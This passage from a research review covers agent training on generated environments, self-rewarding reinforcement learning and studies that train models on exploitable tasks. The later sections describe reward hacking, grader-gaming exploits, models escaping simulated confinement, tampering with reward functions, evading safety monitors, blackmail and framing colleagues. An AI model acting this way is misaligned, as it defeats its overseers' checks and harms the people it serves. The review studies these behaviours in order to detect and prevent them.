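Practice with the interface may also explain the gains. The researchers adapted all three benchmarks to the interface the agents had trained on, where they call every tool through one general command, and the untrained models had not practised using it. Two other runs suggest that this familiarity wasn't enough for the smaller models. When GPT-5 simulated the environments but the tasks and tools stayed the same, BFCL scores rose only 0.6 points for the 4B model and fell 1.3 for the 8B, though the 14B model gained 6.4 points, compared with 8.9 in the coded environments. When code alone decided the reward, the 4B model gained just 0.7 points.

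The size of the gain also depended on how much history the agent saw. The main agents saw only the last three turns in both training and testing. A 4B agent that saw its full history reached 55.4% on BFCL, barely above the untrained model's 54.9%. The same tasks gave a gain of nearly 10 points or almost none, depending on the reward and the amount of history, so one failed attempt at training on generated tasks doesn't show that the tasks were bad.

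Training in a wider variety of environments also helped. Compared with the untrained model, the 4B model performed much worse after training in only 10 environments, substantially better after training in 100, and better still after training in 526.

EnvScaler, a rival system with 191 environments built around existing tasks, raised the 8B model's τ²-bench score to 39.4%, above the 33.5% in the table, but lowered its BFCL score from 53.8% to 36.8%. A developer watching only the training reward might never have noticed that drop. According to two LLM judges, bugs blocked about half of EnvScaler's tasks, compared with 12% to 14% of the tasks in the 526-environment system's collection. EnvScaler still did better on τ²-bench, possibly because its tasks were more relevant. *Agent World Model* suggests that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with that benchmark.

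Chang and colleagues at Amazon provide something close to an independent replication. In one stage of training Rufus-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, they used about 2,000 filtered tasks from the same collection of invented environments. This stage raised the score on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, from 35.0% to 42.8%, and the score on the shop tasks in τ²-bench from 74.0% to 83.8%. Scores on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following held steady or rose slightly.

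Chang and colleagues changed the tasks, the server code and the scoring, so this isn't a strict replication, but some of the changes make the result more informative. Rufus-Air called tools by name instead of through the general command, so familiarity with that interface can't explain its gains. It also improved when code alone decided the reward, which had barely helped the 4B model. That could be because Rufus-Air is much larger, or because Chang and colleagues first removed tasks that neither their model nor a stronger one ever passed.

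Their next stage, on about 4,000 terminal and software tasks, had smaller effects. Scores rose by 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified, but the SWE-bench gain had disappeared by the end of the full training process. Chang and colleagues say they stopped this stage when they ran out of computing time, so a longer run might have done better.

### What would change with an unknown objective

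The most important question for the company is how much these results depend on the researchers knowing what the test would be like. Two teams could each write the environment profile and user preferences for AgentEvolver's generator, one with access to the benchmark and the other with only the tool documentation. The difference between the resulting agents' official scores would measure how much access to the benchmark helped. A third run with deliberately poor guesses, such as asking for one-step tasks when the test has ten-step ones, would estimate how badly the company could do if it misjudged its customers.

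The trained agents also get help from stronger models, which explore and judge in AgentEvolver. In *Agent-World* (2026), a different system from *Agent World Model*, GPT-OSS-120B writes the tasks, and the agents imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by a version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 before reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement in such systems may come from knowledge copied from the stronger models.

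Two control runs would help here. In one, the agent's own starting model, rather than the stronger model, would explore, write the tasks and judge the attempts. In the other, the agent would imitate the stronger model's reference solutions, with no reinforcement learning. If imitation gave the same official score, training on the proxy reward would have added nothing. The company might not care whether the gains depend on a stronger model, since it can pay for one, but a laboratory training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use.

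It's also possible that almost any practice would have helped. An agent that starts at 1.8% may mainly need to learn how to write a valid command, which it could learn from tasks unlike the real ones. To test this, researchers could train a second agent on the same number of one-tool tasks from the same sandbox and compare the two on multi-tool test tasks. A run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on correct scoring. Researchers have tried this with mathematics problems.

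Training and testing an agent in the same environment is fair when developers will deploy it there. The company's agent should learn how the payments tool works before launch. But the results don't show how the agent would handle a new tool. AppWorld's harder test includes applications that don't appear in the official training tasks, but a generator free to explore the whole sandbox could already have found them. Researchers could stop the generator from exploring some of AppWorld's nine applications, then test the agent on tasks that need them.

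Researchers can also use official scores to choose settings or decide when to stop training. In Rufus-Air's coding stage, for example, Chang and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored highest on LiveCodeBench, then reported the stage's gain on the same benchmark. In a blind run, researchers would make these choices using only the proxy objective and run the official test once, at the end. Comparing that score with the best score from an ordinary search over settings would show how much choosing by official scores raises the result.

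Finally, the main results tables in these papers don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Avg@8 averages eight attempts by one trained agent, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if training started from another random seed. If scores from separate training runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Variation of that size could not plausibly explain AgentEvolver's 21-point gain on AppWorld, but it could explain the 2.4-point lead of Envs-FORGE over Evol-Instruct. With five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between their average scores would fall to 1.9 points.

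None of these controls covers the unspecified case, where nobody has decided what the agent is for. In every experiment here, someone had settled the benchmark's tasks and scoring rules before training began. In the closest test of the unspecified case, developers would train and freeze an agent before people who hadn't seen the generated tasks made their requests and decided what counts as success. The developers couldn't tune the agent to that test, and the models that wrote the training tasks couldn't have memorised it.

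## Training on a model's own agreement, confidence or invented problems

The agents in those benchmark experiments mostly learned from a separate grader, often a stronger model. Other researchers have removed the grader and taken the reward from the model being trained. They mainly use mathematics and code, because they can hide the correct answers during training and measure the model's accuracy afterwards.

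### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer $y^*$ becomes the label. Each answer $y_i$ then earns

$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 47, but anyone who counts the multiples of 15 twice gets 53. The table shows two possible groups of eight attempts and the advantages that group-relative training would assign.

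| Answer | Attempts, right vote | Advantage | Attempts, wrong vote | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (correct) | 5 | +0.77 | 3 | −1.00 |
| 53 (double counting) | 2 | −1.29 | 4 | +1.00 |
| 46 (arithmetic slip) | 1 | −1.29 | 1 | −1.00 |

The first group teaches the model to count correctly, while the second teaches it to double count, which makes 53 more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and adds a tool check to the vote. For this question, a short program that counted the numbers would show which answer is correct.

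If the model learned each problem separately, training on its majority vote would mostly make it more likely to give the answers it already gives most often. Suppose each problem has only two candidate answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on 60% of problems and 30% of the time on the rest. Long training would tend to make it always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. Its accuracy would rise from 54% to 60%, but its chance of at least one success in eight attempts would fall from 98% to 60%.

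In practice the gains were much larger. Zuo and colleagues trained models on the benchmark questions with the answers hidden, so there was no task mismatch. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition for strong school students. Its average over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. The average for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose less, from 26.8% to 35.0%. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others.

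On another competition set, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of its first votes. The model must therefore have learned to solve some problems where its first vote was wrong, presumably through habits learned on other problems. One such habit may have been finishing the answer. Before training, the smaller model scored 25.9% on the easiest problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but 36.3% on those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or word fragments) against a limit of 3,072, so many probably hit the limit before finishing. Training cut the average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on these problems to 71.2%.

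Zuo and colleagues also attribute the method's success to rewards that are often right even when the voted label is wrong. On AIME 2024, the label was initially right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right, because the model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the wrong label and correctly earned zero. However, the untrained model was right about 13% of the time, so giving every answer zero would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. When the label is wrong, training directly makes only wrong answers more likely.

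### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use the model's confidence as the reward. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The reward, called self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the tokens of a response $o$:

$$u(o) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal{V}|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}} \log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\, p_i(j)\big)$$

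Here $p_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at step $i$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score is 0 when all four are equally likely, 0.43 when one has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 when one has 97% and the others 1% each. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so it can help only because models tend to be more confident when they are right.

Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on held-out ones.

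| Model | Untrained | Trained with correct answers | Trained on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2% | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Confidence training also improved the 3B Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct mathematics answers gave 8.5%. This advantage looks fragile, because confidence training gave only 8% to 9% with a much weaker KL penalty or none, and the two rewards gave almost equal programming scores for the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models.

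The method's original settings made the 7B model solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one, so Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt and lowered the learning rate. When they used a frozen copy of the starting model to measure confidence, the agent learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. Measuring confidence with the current version of the model avoided this exploit in their runs.

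### Inventing the problems as well

Training on votes or confidence still relies on problems written by people. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes coding tasks and solves them. For example, it can write a program, choose an input and ask what the program returns. A code executor runs the program to find the right answer.

*R-Zero* (2025) has no such executor. A challenger model writes problems for a solver model, and the majority vote among the solver's answers supplies the labels. If the challenger gets better at writing hard problems, the votes are likely to become less reliable. *Dr. Zero* (2026) also trains a proposer and a solver, but on search questions, and it grounds them in an external search environment.

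| Method | Source of the problems | Outside check on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (Zuo and colleagues) | People | None |
| Confidence (Zhao and colleagues) | People | None |
| *Absolute Zero* | The model | Code executor |
| R-Zero | Challenger model | None |
| *Dr. Zero* | Proposer model | Search environment |

A code executor removes most of the reward error but leaves the task mismatch, because running a program doesn't show whether anyone would want it. The company's own tools could similarly check whether a refund went through.

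### Random and incorrect rewards

All these methods raise the question of how much the reward contributed. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by making the reward progressively worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training, on the same mathematics problems with five different rewards.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
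|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For the third reward, the researchers kept only the problems where the vote was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. The coin toss was independent of the response, yet it produced 74% of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The gains were similar when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though the model reached them at different speeds.

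Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. Llama models and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, nearly always stayed about the same or got worse with random and incorrect rewards.

They also repeated the voting method from *TTRL* and found that it often failed on models outside the Qwen family. This conflicts with the gains that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama models. The two teams' test setups evidently differ, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 48.6% on MATH-500 in one paper and 36.8% in the other.

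### Why a coin toss can improve a model

One explanation is that training brings out a skill the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time. The paper lists the accuracy of responses without code as both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses containing code to as much as 95.6%.

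A prompting experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers made the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models, which don't use code well to solve problems.

But the extra code can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, increasing the share of code to 95.6% would have raised the overall score to about 59%, and that rise is less than half of the actual 21.4-point gain. When Shao and colleagues combined the incorrect reward with a ban on Python, MATH-500 scores still rose as much as before. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition.

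Random rewards can favour a habit even though their average advantage is zero, which should make rewarded and unrewarded attempts cancel out. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, $\varepsilon$, from its value when the model generated the attempts.

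With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 90% has a lower limit of 72%, where clipping blocks updates that would reduce its probability further. Its upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping never blocks updates that increase its probability. A token that starts at 10% has limits of 8% and 12% and can reach both. Clipping therefore tends to favour tokens that were already very likely. When the researchers removed clipping in three ways, they no longer saw a consistent gain, and runs with different random seeds improved or worsened by chance.

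A rival explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that poor rewards lead models to recall memorised answers.

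The original experiments give mixed evidence on whether the models were recalling answers. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, or about three questions. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the four substitute rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall of answers wouldn't explain.

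The contamination and clipping explanations are compatible, since clipping could amplify recall as easily as code. A third explanation challenges the clipping account more directly. *Checking the Checkers* cites work finding that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also warns that the prompt can greatly change Qwen-Math's starting score, so part of a reported gain may come from a badly chosen prompt.

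*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studied the effect in OLMo-2. Two versions of the model changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts with random rewards. In another test, the "questions" were sequences of random tokens, and the results depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction came with them. The starting model and the prompt can therefore affect the results even when the reward contains no information. It is still unclear how much each of the three explanations matters.

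### When agreement rises and accuracy collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes for longer. On two of three training sets, its best held-out scores matched those from training with correct answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the final performance reached with correct answers, then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

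The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in agreement. The model had learned to respond to every problem with what looked like random text followed by nearly the same final answer. This earns the maximum reward because all the attempts agree, and it is hard to escape because identical rewards give every attempt an advantage of zero. It is an extreme form of the overoptimisation seen in earlier experiments.

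Training on a small test set did not cause the same collapse. With only 30 questions, the model could settle on a separate answer to each, and then had nothing more to learn from the votes. With a large training set, the model kept seeing new questions, and it was easier to learn one answer for all of them. So although *TTRL* was stable on small benchmarks, it may not be for a company that trains on thousands of generated tasks.

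Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Early stopping worked with correct answers to just 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, because accuracy peaked at about the same time on every held-out test.
- Fixed labels, voted on once by the untrained model, made training much more stable and gave similar performance.
- Training on the easiest third of problems prevented the collapse over three passes through the data. The researchers could select these problems by how strongly the votes agreed, without knowing the answers.

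Freezing the source of the reward prevented collapse here but caused it in the confidence experiments, probably because different things were frozen. A model can match a fixed answer only by giving that answer, but a frozen confidence scorer gives any text a score, so the model can search for text that scores higher than it should.

Other proposals try to make the votes more reliable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across different versions of a question or takes the reward from something other than the current model. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong and otherwise uses votes to rule out unlikely answers. A strict threshold doesn't help if most attempts make the same mistake, such as double counting. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a simple vote wastes the information in minority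 answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when such labels are reliable.

### New ability, sharper habits and the missing controls

Researchers disagree about whether these methods teach a model anything new. The evidence so far mostly suggests that they sharpen the model, making it more likely to give answers it could already produce. Zuo and colleagues' gains shrank from 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 17 on the hardest. Confidence training also failed on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which started near zero, probably because it couldn't yet handle the chat format. Training on correct answers may do more, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code first rose and then fell during such training while its reasoning in ordinary language improved, which Shao and colleagues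 interpret as real learning.

A stronger test would give the untrained model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If it never solves a problem that the trained model solves regularly, training has probably added a new ability. If it solves the problem occasionally, training may only have made success more frequent, which would still be valuable to a customer who asks once.

A held-out gain alone doesn't show that the reward carried useful information. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on voted labels gained 27.1 points over the untrained model, but only 5.7 points over training on random rewards. Shafayat and colleagues used only this model, so their early gains are weak evidence that the votes were informative. Zhao and colleagues ran a random-reward control on Qwen2.5-3B, and it severely damaged the model. Together with the gains on Llama and OLMo, this makes their case for using confidence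 as a reward more convincing.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward baselines and tests on several model families. AgentEvolver and CuES, the tool-using systems discussed earlier, need these controls too, because both trained only Qwen2.5 models. Rewards from a naive judge barely improved AgentEvolver's agent, which suggests that not every reward would have worked, but those rewards weren't random, so the result can't replace a random-reward baseline.

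The company could train a second agent on random rewards and compare the two on real requests, but the grading would be expensive. At success rates near 50%, detecting a difference of 5.7 percentage points would take about 600 graded requests per agent, even if the difference only had to be two standard errors.

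## Experiments that train models on exploitable tasks

A task is exploitable if an agent can earn the reward without doing the task. Suppose the company's generator writes a refund task, but the refund tool is broken and the verifier only checks whether the payment has the status "refunded". Every honest attempt fails. If one of eight attempts changes the status without moving any money, group-relative training gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven honest failures −0.38. Training therefore encourages the exploit and discourages honest work.

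The agent might learn only to change payment statuses, or it might learn to look for weaknesses in whatever scores it, or to care less in general about what people want. Several teams have deliberately trained models on exploitable tasks to find out which of these happens.

### Eighty flawed environments

In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a large "Opus"-class Claude model on 80 real training environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), monitoring had detected models exploiting some of these environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable.

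The researchers then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on recent security incidents, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Another language model made up the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function, give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

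The researchers also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model from before this training and on several public Claude models. None misbehaved to the same degree as the trained model. The earlier version is the better comparison because it differs from the trained model only in the training on exploitable tasks. Anthropic's summary gives no rates and doesn't rule out some misbehaviour in the other models.

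The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the effect as limited to graded tasks. On requests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, the trained model was no worse than the ordinary one. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

Anthropic's summary fits this account, since its examples all involve a task or a grader, but the summary doesn't cover ordinary requests. The transfer is narrow in the kind of situation it needs but not in how serious the behavior is, since helping with a terrorist plot is far more serious than cheating on a coding test.

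OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that adapts its behaviour to what it infers its grader rewards. Graders here include monitors that watch a model after release. The company's agent might therefore behave well in ordinary conversations and badly in those that end with a customer satisfaction survey.

### Broad misbehaviour after coding exploits

An earlier Anthropic study found much broader effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, either by putting hints in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about the exploits. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of Anthropic's real coding environments.

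The model learned to cheat, and The Decoder reports that it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. Nobody had trained it to deceive. This spread from a narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others is usually called *emergent misalignment*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that the broader effects, including sabotage-like behaviour, appeared in some of the evaluations.

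The instructions given during training had a large effect on the model's other behaviour. Strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder. When the instructions described hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the model still hacked, but this didn't lead to other misbehaviour. One explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, and hacking with permission doesn't teach this because it breaks no rule.

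Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described two exploits in the prompt. Within 24 training steps, the runs that learned to hack were hacking in nearly every attempt.

They scored misalignment as an average of ten measures. Eight came from an automated audit, and the other two were staged scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct. Scores rose clearly only in runs where the model learned to hack. With inoculation prompts, the hacking models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Some of the measures are loose, however, including one that counts anything "disappointing or unwanted" that the model does.

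In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two families of open models, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Their results were less consistent. Most models learned to hack, but high rates of misalignment appeared only in some tests. One Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in 2.5% to 5.5% of trials in the other three tests.

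Their overall score for that model is 12.8%, which equals the sum of the rates on four tests divided by six, even though they had dropped two of the original six tests. Dividing by four gives about 19%. With either divisor, the framing scenario accounts for 84% of the total, so the score mostly reflects one kind of misbehaviour.

### Learning exploits by imitation

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training, in which a model imitates example responses. Each prompt states how the answer will be graded, and the example response exploits that method. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one task that asks for a thank-you note and scores it by counting phrases such as "grateful".

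The models also exploited unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones with more serious exploits. Some of the models became misaligned in other ways too. The models never earned a reward for an exploit, so neither effect requires reinforcement learning.

Models differ in how readily they learn to use exploits unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on example exploits. When the prompt didn't ask for exploits, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

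*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that training on a few hacking demonstrations before reinforcement learning was enough to start hacking in models that otherwise resisted it. If the company first trained its agent to imitate a stronger model's attempts, a few cheating attempts among them could have the same effect.

### Hacking without broad misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of exploitable coding environments. They gave the models no documents or hints about the exploits. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so.

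The hacking carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, such as a chess environment where the model could cheat. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. On the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's 2025 study, scores stayed around zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward or a bad character.

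Khursheed and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-OSS-20b on some of the same environments. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by using an exploit, its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. Severe misalignment stayed near zero, though the model took harmful actions slightly more often in one set of staged scenarios.

| Study | Models | How they learned to hack | Misbehaviour beyond hacking |
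|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Claude, Opus class | Reinforcement learning in 80 flawed environments | Severe when graded, reportedly normal otherwise |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Documents or hints, then reinforcement learning | Broad |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints, then reinforcement learning | Broad |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents, hints or both, then reinforcement learning | Inconsistent |
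| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5 | Reinforcement learning without hints | Near zero |
| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20b | Reinforcement learning | Severe misalignment near zero |
| Taylor and colleagues | Several | Imitation | Some models only |

### Why the results differ

The choice of model probably matters. GPT-OSS-120b showed little or no broad misalignment for either team. But Yudelson and Ivanov found that it became broadly misaligned after imitating insecure code, as did their other model. Model family can't explain the contrast between Anthropic's two studies, since both used Claude.

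Those two studies may have started with models at different stages of training. The 2025 study began with a pretrained model, while the model in the 2026 study refused harmful requests, which suggests it had already been through safety training. Such training might keep learned hacking from affecting the rest of the model's behaviour. But Jose and Stastny started with Llama-3.3-70B, a finished chat model, and it still became broadly misaligned.

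Another possibility is that documents about reward hacking teach a model to associate it with bad character. Llama became misaligned without such documents, so they aren't necessary, but the hints in its prompt could have had a similar effect. Yudelson and Ivanov used neither documents nor hints, but they did tell GPT-OSS that hacking was a sign of a "broken, misaligned model". This caused no broader misbehaviour, but the test was weak because they added the warning to a model that already hacked and trained it for only about 50 more steps.

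Researchers disagree about whether training on more varied exploits produces more misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expected it to, because a model that can't memorise a few tricks might learn to seek reward in general. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. Llama learned two exploits and became broadly misaligned, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned many and didn't. But the two experiments differed in too many other respects to isolate the effect of variety.

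The amount of training is a less likely explanation. Llama's misalignment rose as it learned to hack, then levelled off once all its attempts earned the same reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also links hacking and misalignment in time. Across training checkpoints, a signal measured on coding tasks explained 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to other questions, and it rose about 45 steps before misalignment did. Hacking and misalignment could still have a common cause.

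The studies disagree partly because they define misbehaviour differently. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders counted gibberish and evasive answers from open models as misaligned, and wrote a stricter rule. But Yudelson and Ivanov got scores near zero on the same six tests that had revealed broad misbehaviour in Claude, so definitions can't explain all of the disagreement.

The tests may also lack the cue that brings out the misbehaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for an answer in a format resembling code.

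The grading cue in Qi and colleagues' study seems to work in a similar way. Yudelson and Ivanov's models may have a trigger too, and a reader of their post asked whether they had tried prompts that resembled the training tasks. Researchers could check by giving the models from all these studies the same tests in three versions: plain, with a coding format, and with a visible grader. If the models that seem to have learned only narrow misbehavior misbehaved on these tests only when given a cue, the dispute would largely be about which prompts to use.

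Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model might see cheating a grader as serving a good cause, and so have no reason to think of itself as a villain. It cites an earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code for a class stayed aligned on other tasks. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on such data, misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from training. An innocent explanation may therefore limit when a model misbehaves, but not prevent it entirely.

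The blog also describes the writer Nostalgebraist's suspicion that models carry quick habits over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but not elaborate plans. The Olmo model that framed its colleague is a counterexample, at least in a staged scenario, because framing someone takes planning and the scenario had no score.

Published results could also exaggerate how common broad transfer is. Another reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post reported several unpublished attempts to produce it with reinforcement learning, all of which had failed.

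### Selected environments and simulated tests

Anthropic says it deliberately chose environments known to be bad for its 2026 study, to see what a model trained without its usual protections would do. When it reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them, and some of those were broken or misconfigured rather than exploitable. Training a model entirely on exploitable environments can show that they can cause severe misbehaviour, but not how much they would cause if they made up only 10% of the environments.

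Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, which suggests that a small share isn't necessarily safe. But they used supervised training, where the model learns something from every bad example. In reinforcement learning, an exploitable environment has no such effect until the model finds the exploit.

The tests were simulated as well, and a model might act differently if it believed real people would be harmed. The comparison models faced the same cybersecurity simulations, so the simulation alone can't explain the difference between them and the trained model. But training on exploitable tasks might have made the model more willing to misbehave specifically in situations that look artificial.

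In a later assessment, Anthropic tested newer Claude models in a simulated copy of a real incident. The models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Awareness of a test can also reduce misbehavior. When Golechha and colleagues told a hacking model that it was being evaluated, it misbehaved less, and this had a larger effect than asking it to act ethically. The model may have treated "evaluation" as a test of its conduct, whereas Qi and colleagues' model treated it as a score to win. The differences were small, and Golechha and colleagues tested only two models.

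The experiment also doesn't prove that flawed environments caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects that they contributed but doesn't consider them the only cause. Its later assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the most worrying incident, and such reasoning hadn't become more common during reinforcement learning.

### Remedies during training

Repairing the tasks is the most direct remedy. When Jose and Stastny removed the exploits from their coding environment, training in it didn't produce the misalignment seen in the hacking models. Repair also keeps the agent from learning to cheat, which matters to a company whose customers want refunds.

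The flaws are hard to find in time. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in a model called Mythos Preview, which had started writing notes to an imagined reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Anthropic credits this work with making severe misbehaviour less likely in its released models, but it has no versions of those models trained without the repairs for comparison.

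If developers can detect exploits but not prevent them, they can lower the reward for attempts that use an exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties, negative rewards and inoculation prompts in the small model Qwen3-4B. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment without the exploitable flaw.

Inoculation prompting doesn't require the company to detect reward hacking, but it doesn't stop the hacking either. The company could tell its agent during training that passing the verifier is all that matters. This might keep the hacking from affecting the agent's conduct elsewhere, but the agent would still learn to mark payments as refunded without refunding them.

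The evidence for inoculation is also mixed. In Golechha and colleagues' two staged scenarios, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt came to trigger misbehaviour, as did harmless prompts of a similar form. The problem was smaller but remained when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

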